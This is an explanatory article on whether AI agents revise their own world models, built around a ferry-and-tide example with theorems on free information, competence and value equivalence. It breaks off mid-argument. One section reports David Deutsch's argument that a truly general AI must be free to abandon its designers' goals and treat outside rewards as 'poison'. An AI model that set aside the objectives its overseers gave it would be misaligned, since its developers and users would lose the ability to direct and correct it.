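# Whether AI agents should revise their own world models, and how goal-directed agents assess them

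## What it means for an agent to have and revise a world model

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Examples include a chess program and a language model that books flights. Many agents act on a world model, meaning whatever in the agent predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Ordinary learning corrects errors of detail in a world model, such as a wrong estimate of how long a journey usually takes. A deeper error occurs when the model has no way to represent something that matters. Researchers disagree about whether pursuing an objective is enough to make an agent find and repair these deeper errors, or whether designers must build it to seek a better theory of the world.

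The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI programs used hand-built models of blocks on a table. These models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn an approximation of their surroundings from experience.

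### Agents, objectives and models

An agent's policy is the rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns its next action, or a probability for each possible action. The agent's objective is what its designers built or trained it to achieve. They often write it as a reward or utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. An objective is fixed if the agent cannot change it.

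An agent's objective and its world model can fail separately. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose goal is harmless but whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The paper still counts the drone as unsafe, because it will set the pizza down in traffic.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, considers the term "world model" ambiguous and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure or dynamics that helps with prediction or decisions. Other researchers use the term only for models that predict the next state.

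An explicit world model is a simulator that the agent uses to predict the results of several candidate actions before choosing one. An engineer who wants to add a missing variable to it knows where to put it. An implicit model has no separate simulator, and its knowledge is in the agent's learned representations, according to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026). In agents built on large language models, partial world models are usually scattered across prompts, model weights, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update, according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026).

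A model can even be implicit in behaviour alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an outsider who can set a sufficiently capable agent enough different goals can reconstruct the odds by which its environment works, just by watching what it chooses. Suppose that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result with unknown probability *p*. The outsider gives the agent an either-or goal: take the action *m* times and get the result at most *k* times, or take it *m* times and get the result more than *k* times. The agent must commit itself with its first move. A competent agent goes for the likelier branch, so its choice flips as *k* passes roughly *pm*, and the point where it flips gives *p* away. The error in the estimate is at most

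$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *n* is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ is its shortfall from the best possible success rate. For *p* = 0.9, an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best success rate on every goal of up to 101 steps reveals *p* to within about 0.045.

The theorem has limits that matter for revision. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. It also requires goals that extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an optimal myopic agent, whose goals all concern the next step, puts no useful bound on the probabilities. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that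 see only part of the state and to agents that randomise.

### A ferry with no tide in its model

An agent that runs a ferry can illustrate the disagreement. In each time slot, the agent decides whether to sail. It earns +1 for an on-time crossing, −1 for a late one and 0 for staying in port. The tide is strong in half of all slots. Crossings are late 90% of the time in a strong tide and 10% of the time in a weak one. The agent's model omits the tide and gives every crossing the same unknown chance of being late.

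Over many crossings, that chance averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Sailing is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, the same as staying in port, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. But sailing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 in a weak tide and −0.8 in a strong one. An agent that could tell weak tides from strong ones could average 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per slot by sailing only in weak ones.

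Without the concept of tides, the agent thus loses up to 0.4 per slot, although the tideless model's one forecast, that half of all crossings run late, is exactly right. Whether the agent could recover any of that 0.4 depends on whether it can observe a tide gauge, some substitute for one, or neither.

### Four degrees of change

An agent can update its estimate of the current state of the world without revising its world model. For example, a ferry in fog that works out its position from its speed and heading forms a new estimate of where it is, but its model of how boats move stays the same. The standard method is filtering, which Zhu describes in two steps. The agent first runs its probabilities for the previous state through the known dynamics to forecast the current state. It then weights the probability of each forecast state by how well that state fits the new observation, and rescales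 the probabilities so that they sum to one.

Often the agent does not know how its environment works and has a list of candidates instead. The set of possible worlds to which its model gives any probability is its hypothesis class, and updating means shifting probability among the hypotheses in that class. Bayes' rule governs the shift:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *D* the data. Suppose the ferry agent starts with three equally likely lateness rates, 10%, 50% and 90%, and then sees ten late crossings in twenty. Its probability that the rate is 50% rises to over 99.9%. But if *P*(*h*) starts at zero, it stays zero whatever the data, so updating will never add tides to the model of the agent that started without them, however long it sails.

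Adding a hypothesis is a larger revision. Suppose the agent's log has always included the hour of departure, but in its model, lateness has never depended on the hour. Allowing for that dependence enlarges the hypothesis class without changing the vocabulary.

The most drastic change is a new set of concepts. The log does not record tides, so the agent must first form the idea of some condition of the water that differs between slots that looked alike. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) shows that difficulties remain even after the agent has discovered the new variable. Every state it recorded earlier lacks a value for that variable, and its old probabilities do not cover the new ways in which one variable might depend on another. The paper's method discards the old data but keeps the relative probabilities learned from them, and uses these to build the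 agent's starting point in the larger space.

Model revision includes adding new hypotheses and new concepts, since both change the hypothesis class. There is no sharp border between the two. For example, an agent that notices that lateness recurs in a cycle of a little over twelve hours has formed a new hypothesis, but it has also partly discovered the concept of a tide.

Economists and logicians who study "unawareness" draw the line between updating and revision in much the same place. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), becoming aware of a proposition and learning that it is true are two separate steps, and only learning that it is true is a matter of conditioning, the operation in Bayes' rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes two forms of growing awareness from the work of the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Refinement splits existing possibilities more finely, and expansion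 adds possibilities that were not there. The tide is a refinement: "late crossing" becomes "late in a strong tide" and "late in a weak tide". A harbour that freezes over for the first time would be an expansion. Karni and Vierø's rule for such moments, reverse Bayesianism, has the agent preserve the ratios between its old probabilities:

$$\frac{P_{\text{before}}(A)}{P_{\text{before}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(A)}{P_{\text{after}}(B)}$$

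Here *A* and *B* are any two events the agent could already describe, and the subscripts mark its probabilities before and after the discovery. In the ferry example, late and punctual crossings stay equally likely once the agent adds the tide to its model. The rule does not specify how to divide the probability of each between strong and weak tides, and the 0.4 depends entirely on that division.

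*Unintended Consequences* (2026) explains why it is hard for an agent to set aside a little probability for whatever it has missed. If the agent knew which models it was leaving out, it could solve the problem by giving them some probability at once, but an agent that knows only *that* it is leaving something out cannot foresee which observation would make it give up its present view. The paper uses a cruder substitute, in which the agent estimates how likely each action is to produce a surprise and uses a single number for what a surprise would be worth.

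The first two degrees of change have an accepted rule, even where nobody can compute it exactly. The dispute is about what would make an agent look for new hypotheses and new concepts, and by what standard it is wrong if it never does.

### Two standards of rationality

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no unified definition of a rational agent in the field. They distinguish rational behaviour from rational reasoning, and note that behaviour is usually easier to assess because it can be observed.

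The performance standard judges an agent by its behaviour. Its classic statement is in "Intelligent Agents", the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). They define an ideal rational agent as one that, whatever it has perceived, does what can be expected to maximise its performance measure, given those perceptions and its built-in knowledge. Outside observers set the measure, because an agent that graded itself could succeed by deceiving itself. The definition does not require omniscience. A pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner was not irrational to cross. In Russell and Norvig's view, radar for falling doors would make the pedestrian more successful but no more rational. By the same reasoning, a ferry agent with no gauge and no other sign of the tide has done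 nothing wrong in averaging zero.

A gauge on the quay that the agent ignores is a harder case, because the verdict depends on what "expected" means. If the expectation comes from the agent's own tideless model, ignoring the gauge is rational, since in that model the reading makes no difference. If it comes from the true odds, the agent loses 0.4 per slot by ignoring the gauge. A later edition of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, states that a rational agent should learn what it can to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge, which tends to support using the true odds. Its cautionary example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and will do so dozens of times. On this reading, the performance standard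 is the view that an agent is rational to the degree that it achieves its objective, given what it can observe, so its model matters only through its effect on the score.

The understanding standard applies directly to the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* distinguishes instrumental rationality, systematically achieving one's values, from epistemic rationality, systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs. Accuracy alone is too weak a test in the ferry example, where the forecast of 50% is accurate on average. The understanding standard therefore also requires that the agent's theory explain *why* half the crossings run late, and that the agent be ready to replace it with a theory that explains this better. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls this conduct truth-seeking, which includes questioning one's own representations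 and looking for evidence against them. According to the paper, present agents do not do this of their own accord, and pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else.

The textbook allows both standards. Its learning agent needs the external performance measure to find out what is good, but it can learn how the world works by checking its predictions against experiment. The textbook uses Galileo as an example of exploration, since he dropped rocks from a tower to get a better theory of motion.

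Several versions of the ferry example show how much assessments under the two standards can differ. In one, the harbourmaster raises a red flag whenever the tide is strong, and the agent believes that the flag itself slows boats down.

| Agent's theory | What it can see | What it does | Average reward per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tide | Nothing about the tide | Sails or stays, no matter which | 0 |
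| Correct theory of the tide | Nothing about the tide | Sails or stays, no matter which | 0 |
| Correct theory of the tide | Tide gauge | Sails in weak tides | +0.4 |
| Red flags delay boats | Red flag | Sails when no flag is up | +0.4 |
| Correct theory of the tide | Tide gauge | Sails only in strong tides, to study them | −0.4 |

The flag agent does as well as any agent could, even though its theory is false. The agent that studies strong tides has a true theory but does worse than a boat tied to the quay. If an agent cannot observe the tide, having the true theory does not improve its results. The flag agent's false theory hurts its performance only when circumstances change. For example, if the harbourmaster goes on leave and the flag stays down, the agent will sail in every slot and its average will fall to zero.

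Something similar has happened with a real system. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan, though it had learned no coherent map of the streets. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A defender of the performance standard can reply that the first test was too narrow, and that testing under enough different conditions would have caught the fault.

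There are three views on this disagreement. The first is that competent pursuit of an objective is enough, because the agent will seek out and repair the errors that matter to it. This view relies on a theorem about the value of free information. The second is that an agent must aim to understand the world and want a better theory of it for its own sake, because an agent guided only by reward may keep a misspecified model (one whose hypothesis class does not contain the truth). The third is that modelling and acting should be kept separate, so that the system that builds and revises the theory has no objective of its own to pursue in the world.

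## The view that performance is enough

An agent that chooses actions by predicting their consequences will choose worse actions when its predictions are wrong, so it has a reason to predict well whatever its objective. People who hold that performance is enough conclude that a designer can set the objective, make the agent capable, and expect a good world model to follow. Several theorems support parts of this reasoning. The oldest concerns information that an agent can get without giving anything up.

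### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note on a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A gambler can estimate a horse's chance of winning from the jockey's name alone, or from the name and many other facts. Each estimate can be correct for the evidence behind it, so the puzzle is why the gambler should prefer the second. Good's answer, as set out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), is that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. The paper also traces earlier versions of the result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

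The proof takes a few lines. Let *u*(*a*, *h*) be the utility of action *a* if hypothesis *h* is true. An agent that chooses at once can expect

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,u(a,h)$$

An agent that first makes an observation, with possible results *e*, can pick a different action for each result:

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid e)\,u(a,h)$$

Bayes' rule allows *P*(*e*)*P*(*h* | *e*) to be replaced by *P*(*e* | *h*)*P*(*h*). Write *g*(*a*, *e*) for the sum over *h* of *P*(*e* | *h*)*P*(*h*)*u*(*a*, *h*), which is the part of action *a*'s expected utility that comes from cases where the result is *e*. Then

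$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e \max_a g(a,e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e g(a,e) = V_{\text{now}}$$

Choosing the best action separately for each observation cannot do worse than choosing one action for all of them. The two approaches do equally well only when some single action is best for every observation.

For the ferry agent that knows about the tide but cannot see it, sailing is worth 0 on average, because the +0.8 of a weak tide and the −0.8 of a strong one cancel out. A free tide gauge lets the agent sail only when it reads weak, which raises the value to 0.4 per slot. A gauge that is right only three times in four still raises it to 0.2. If a late crossing carried no penalty, sailing would be worth +0.9 in a weak tide and +0.1 in a strong one. The agent would then sail whatever the gauge read, so even a perfect gauge would add no value.

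In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the proof assumes looking does not disturb the thing the agent wants to know about. This assumption fails in Skyrms's example from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. An agent that reads the gauge correctly but compulsively chooses to lose, sailing only in strong tides, would do better without a gauge.

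The theorem also assumes that the agent values an action by what it brings about. An agent that follows evidential decision theory values an action by what choosing it would indicate, and may refuse free information. Skyrms's example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave alone a visible $1,000 in a second box. An evidential agent leaves the $1,000 because doing so is a sign that the million is there. If the predictor offers to let the agent look in the opaque box before choosing, the agent expects that it would then take both boxes whatever it saw. Taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so the agent declines to look.

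Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even when the observation does not arrive as a neat statement such as "the gauge reads high", as long as the agent trusts the coming change in its beliefs. Trust here means that the agent's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. Even a change of mind that comes from thinking harder can qualify. But the theorem assumes a fixed list of possible states of the world, so it does not cover an agent that acquires a new concept.

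The proof uses only the agent's own expectations. An agent whose hypotheses all leave out the tide calculates that the gauge is worth nothing, so Good's theorem gives it no reason to look. A defender of the performance standard can answer that a little doubt is enough to change this. Suppose the agent gives 99% probability to its tideless model and 1% to the hypothesis that a high reading means a 90% chance of lateness and a low reading a 10% chance. Sailing on a low reading is then worth 0.01 × 0.8 = +0.008, and sailing on a high one −0.008. The agent will therefore sail only on low readings, expecting to gain 0.004 per slot and actually gaining 0.4.

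The example is an easy case because the tideless model values sailing at exactly zero, so the slightest doubt about the model is enough to make the agent sail. If the model valued sailing at −0.1, an agent with 1% doubt would stay in port unless it looked far enough ahead to accept early losses in order to find out whether the model was wrong. Good's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that information can be gathered without loss.

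### Reasons to seek better beliefs

Good's theorem concerns an observation that is already available, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable agents would look for improvements themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he held that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, he reasoned that an agent that learns faster performs better for the rest of its existence, so it can justify a large effort now to improve its learning. The agent need not value knowledge for its own sake, since even a robot that wants only to win at chess would have a use for chess books and tutors.

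Omohundro also relied on a theorem from economics. Under this theorem, an agent can suffer losses that bring it no benefit unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility and updating its probabilities by Bayes' rule. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that a competitor is exploiting at the time. An agent that can inspect its own design has an incentive to fix the others too, as long as the repair doesn't take too many resources.

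*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends this to how an agent divides its resources. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is that the last unit of resources given to each part of the system should add the same amount to expected utility. Omohundro applied it to hardware for sense organs, storage for memories, and the assignment of language terms to concepts. On this account, an agent would work on improving its concepts until the same effort would add more expected utility elsewhere.

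The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) accepted the core of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He expected agents with many different goals to want better reasoning and more information as means to their ends, but he described exceptions. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and one with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. He gave the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. In the standard model, information that will never affect any decision has no value, so an agent of this kind has no general reason to want it.

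The economic theorem also gives this view limited support. It requires only that an agent's beliefs be consistent with one another, and the tideless ferry agent's beliefs are. If the agent offered even odds on every crossing, a rival with a tide gauge could bet on lateness in strong tides and punctuality in weak ones, and win 90% of the time. The agent would lose money because the rival had better information. Its own beliefs contain no contradiction, so it could not find the mistake by inspecting them. Omohundro's argument shows that a capable agent has a motive to improve its world model, but not that the agent can tell where the model is wrong.

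### What competence requires

Theorems about competence do not address motive. Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must already contain if it succeeds at enough different goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is to reach any of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose length is the depth *n*, and "or" can join alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

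The theorem makes one demand on the agent, a regret bound. For every goal ψ of depth up to *n*, the agent's policy π must satisfy

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi')$$

Here δ is again the agent's shortfall from the best possible success rate. The bound concerns only the agent's results, so it applies whether or not the agent is rational and however it was trained.

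The algorithm recovers each probability from the point at which the agent switches between the either-or branches described earlier. In each attempt, the agent goes to a certain state, takes a certain action, sees where it leads, and returns. Suppose the goal involves ten crossings in a weak tide, each with a 90% chance of being on time. The chance that at most eight are on time is 26%, against 74% for more than eight. The chance that at most nine are on time is 65%, against 35% for all ten. An optimal agent therefore picks "more than" when the threshold is eight and "at most" when it is nine. It switches at the median number of on-time crossings, and the median divided by the total number of crossings is close to the true probability.

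An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two branches are almost equally likely, so its switching point is only approximate. The regret bound limits this error. With δ = 0.1, the agent must achieve at least 90% of the best available chance of success, so it cannot choose a 35% chance when 65% is available.

The error bound given earlier has (*n* − 1)(1 − δ) under a square root in its denominator, so halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that reaches only 10% of the best success rate reveals as much as one that reaches 90%, if it maintains that rate on goals about nine times as deep. Long projects therefore require a good model, even if the agent usually fails at them.

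The error bound is loose for rare events. For an outcome with a 1% chance, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps has an error bound of about 0.015. That is larger than the probability, so the agent may act as if the outcome could never happen. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take goals of about 22,000 steps. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons can manage with sparse models that cover the common transitions. Such models could miss rare disasters, which is a serious gap for anyone concerned about them.

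Real agents also fail completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound. To test how much this matters, Richens and colleagues built a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals. Good average performance was still enough in this small environment for a simplified version of the algorithm to recover the transition probabilities. Its average error was low and fell roughly as 1/√*n*, as in the theorem.

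The result is stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite to argue that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows only that a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond deterministically to each state. Such a controller could respond to every state in the same way, which would hardly count as having a model.

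A defender of the performance standard can argue from the theorem's contrapositive that if an agent's behaviour does not encode accurate odds for its environment, the agent must fall short on some goal within its range. A large enough error of this kind therefore always harms a general agent's performance, and a broad enough set of tests would expose it. The theorem describes agents that are already competent, however, and it does not show that an agent would notice the shortfall or know what to do about it. A trainer can measure regret by comparing the agent with a better one, but the agent sees only its own results and usually does not know what the best possible policy would have achieved.

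Even perfect competence does not determine an agent's whole theory of the world. Two features of the same state may always occur together, as when a harbourmaster flies a red flag whenever the tide is strong. The transition probabilities do not settle which feature causes the other, so an agent could achieve every goal in that harbour while believing that flags raise tides. The false belief does harm only when something changes, for example if the harbourmaster goes on leave and nobody raises the flag.

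An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt covers such changes. As Richens and colleagues report it, an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a wide enough range of shifts in its environment. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### Worlds the agent sees only in part

Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that sees the complete state of its environment, which few real agents do. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops that assumption and replaces the worst-case regret bound with a bound on average regret across tasks. The proofs treat prediction as a series of two-way bets. An agent with low average regret cannot often choose the wrong side when the other is much more likely to win, so it must somehow distinguish the situations that call for different bets.

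The ferry example shows why this requires memory. Suppose there is no gauge, but each tide lasts for two slots. After a late crossing in the first slot, the tide is strong with probability 0.9, so the next crossing will be late with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a punctual first crossing, the probability that the next will be late is 0.18. An agent that remembers the first crossing can therefore win 82% of its bets on the second, while one that remembers nothing wins 50%, however it bets. Any agent whose average shortfall is below 32 percentage points must retain some information about the first crossing.

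Nayebi proves that competent agents in partly observed worlds need this kind of belief-like memory. When the tasks come from a mixture of different regimes, the agent also needs lasting internal variables that track which regime it is in. This brings the performance view closer to the discovery of hidden causes, since something in the ferry agent must now vary with the tide. But that variable only has to separate good sailing days from bad ones, not connect them with water or the moon. The agent can also achieve low regret without drawing distinctions that make little difference to the odds.

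### Accurate only where it matters

Some defenders make a virtue of these gaps. Bostrom's point that useless information has no value suggests that a model need be right only where it affects decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. Their starting point is the Bellman operator, a standard step in working out how good a policy π is:

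$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\,v(S')\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *A* the action that the policy π chooses, *r* the reward, *S′* the next state, *v* an estimate of how good each state is, and γ the discount on future rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v*, if they produce the same result for every combination of state, policy and function. An agent that plans with only those policies and functions can use either model.

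Suppose the ferry agent's state includes the tide and the number of gulls on the quay. If none of the chosen functions depends on gulls, a model can predict them badly and still be value equivalent to the true environment. If the only chosen policy is to stay in port, the model can also be wrong about how tides delay boats. Once the policy of always sailing is added, that second error means the model is no longer value equivalent.

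Grimm and colleagues proved that enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models, until just the true model is left. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, the transition probabilities contain 1,900 free numbers. Five suitably independent policies and ten independent functions leave at most 1,000 degrees of freedom, and the same policies with 20 functions leave none. This fits Richens and colleagues' result that an accurate model is necessary for broad competence but not for narrow competence.

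An agent with limited capacity can benefit from ignoring irrelevant details. Grimm and colleagues showed that the model that best predicts the data may not be value equivalent, even when the agent could have represented one that is. A small model of the harbour might use all its capacity to predict the gulls, which fill most of the log, and have none left for the tide. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models built on value equivalence can outperform conventional models of the same capacity.

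The best-known example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that MuZero's model is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, but not what the next state will look like. The survey calls such a model a "task-relevant misspecification", correct about value even where it is wrong about the observations.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) identifies a flaw in how some systems apply the idea. The losses used to train MuZero and a similar method favour models with too little randomness, even when these get the values wrong. In the ferry example, 90% of crossings in a weak tide are punctual and worth +1, and the rest are worth −1. If the loss is the squared difference between the value of an outcome the model generates and the value of the real one, a model with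 the correct 90% has an average loss of 0.72, while one that always predicts punctuality has a loss of 0.40. Training would favour the second model, which values sailing at +1 instead of +0.8. The paper proposes a corrected loss, and its experiments support using calibrated losses with models that include randomness.

### When prediction and control come apart

Engineers usually train a model to predict well and then judge the agent by how well it acts, and the two scores can diverge. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) credits Lambert and colleagues with naming this "objective mismatch". *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) gives an example from LunarLander, a simulated landing task. As training went on, the model's prediction errors kept falling, but the results of a planner that used the model could rise, peak and then collapse.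 This can happen when the planner, searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, picks ones whose reward the model overestimates. The model's average prediction error can be low despite these overestimates.

An agent can also improve at a task without predicting better. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes a control experiment in which researchers trained agents to predict observations that did not match what their actions had caused. Prediction accuracy fell significantly, but the agents kept a substantial part of the gain in task performance over untrained agents. Correct information about the environment therefore could not explain the whole gain.

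These findings support the claim that overall accuracy is the wrong target. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that a system with finite capacity cannot achieve one. Some researchers therefore weight a model's errors by how much they affect decisions. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) still treats prediction as the aim, but scores the model on the long chains of predictions that a planner needs.

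A high score is poor evidence that an agent has understood its surroundings if, as the same findings suggest, it can succeed with an inaccurate model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes this mismatch as often acceptable for an agent with a single task but critical when the environment changes, because the agent then needs a model that is accurate for its new circumstances.

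A defender can reply that the agent must also perform well under likely changes. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, the designer should add the policies and functions that the agent may need later. Each addition rules out more false models, but also uses up more of the capacity that the narrower model saved. Someone must also choose the additions. If the agent chooses, it has to forecast which parts of the world will matter to it, using the model whose gaps are in question. A ferry agent that has never represented the tide would have no reason to add a policy for reading tide gauges.

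## The view that an agent must aim to understand

An agent can use its objective to rank the errors that its model can describe. The ferry agent whose model leaves out tides cannot describe its most serious error, so it cannot rank it. People who hold the understanding standard doubt that greater capability or broader testing would solve this problem. They think that new ideas do not come from weighing known options, so an agent needs to be committed to looking for them whether or not it can predict a benefit.

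### Where new ideas come from

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch argues for this view from the way people imitate one another. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and collect dry kindling has to guess what each movement is for. Nobody could copy a new and complex skill without such guesses. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the observer also needs a way to correct them. Bayesian updating is not enough, because it only fine-tunes or chooses among guesses the observer already has. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all new knowledge comes from creative conjecture alternating with criticism.

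Nobody disputes the mathematical part of this, since Bayes' rule can't raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. An agent could avoid the problem by starting with a nonzero probability for every world that a computer program could describe, so that no hypothesis is ever new to it. But as Deutsch points out, the space of ideas is far too large to search exhaustively. A real agent works only with the hypotheses it has written down, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify which ones to write.

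Training by reward might still produce an agent that is good at writing them. Deutsch's own account of human origins allows for this. He thinks evolution favoured creative brains because they helped people preserve and copy existing skills, and that innovation brought early humans almost no benefit. If so, the capacity to understand began as a by-product of selection for something else.

Deutsch bases his objection to rewards on the hundreds of thousands of years after people became able to invent, when they invented hardly anything. He attributes this to cultures that used reward and punishment to train children out of any wish to deviate, and he infers that forcing creativity into a single channel makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. This is weak evidence. Small populations could also explain the long stasis, though Deutsch considers them the lesser factor, citing ancient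 Athens. A reward for conformity also differs from a reward for results. For example, an agent that earns +1 for each punctual crossing loses no reward by having an unusual idea about the water.

### Models and goals

In Deutsch's account, every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design came from focusing the program more narrowly on moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A system that could really think might learn to win at chess, but it might also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move or invent another game. It would create its own objectives as it sought understanding, and keep improving them as it would any other ideas. Rewards and punishments from outside would be "poison" to it. Popper held that there is no criterion for the truth of explanations, or even for their probable truth. Deutsch concludes that programmers who want such a system must give up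 defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it.

According to this argument, to model the world an agent must be able to form explanations its designers did not supply, and to criticise them by standards it can improve. On this view, the agent must also be free to abandon any goal its designers wanted it to pursue.

The claim about models can be true without the claim about goals. To work out why crossings run late, the ferry agent has to choose a puzzle to study and drop it if it makes no progress. Its subgoals may change daily while its objective stays the same. The agent could understand the case for caring less about punctuality without acting on it. A fixed objective limits what an agent does, but it limits what the agent can think about only if the designers rule out some ideas to save computing time, as designers of chess programs did. It is harder to keep models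 and goals separate when a new theory replaces the terms that define the objective.

At least one group has designed a system on the assumption that the claims need not be accepted together. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, also borrow from Popper. Their system continually revises its world model to keep it coherent, tests hypotheses internally before acting on them, and can add new dimensions to its description of the world when a prediction fails. Users set its goals and constraints and may change them at any moment, and their deadlines steer its exploration towards what is useful. The paper describes an architecture and reports no experiments, so it shows that such a system can be specified, but not that it finds new concepts well.

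Deutsch still holds his claim about goals. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the test now depends largely on the part about choosing the problem. If a system trained on fixed rewards passed that part too, that would be strong evidence against his view of rewards.

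### Can an agent calculate that it should revise its model?

Deutsch's argument is about where new ideas come from. *One counterexample is enough* (van Hoek, 2026) argues that once an agent has a new idea, no calculation of consequences can justify adopting it. Van Hoek, an infectious-disease modeller, wrote the essay for *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

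The essay answers an argument by DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, about impartial altruists, people who want to do whatever is best for everyone, anywhere and at any time. The argument has three premises:

- P1: To prefer action A to action B on these grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
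- P2: A person whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason.
- P3: Everyone's understanding is in fact that coarse, partly because there are outcomes that nobody has thought of.

It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

Van Hoek accepts P3 and attacks P1, reading it as the claim that every justified preference between actions needs a judgement that one has better consequences. A single exception would refute a claim that general. The proposed exception is an agent that discovers an effect, X, that its model omits. With the tide as X, the argument runs as follows:

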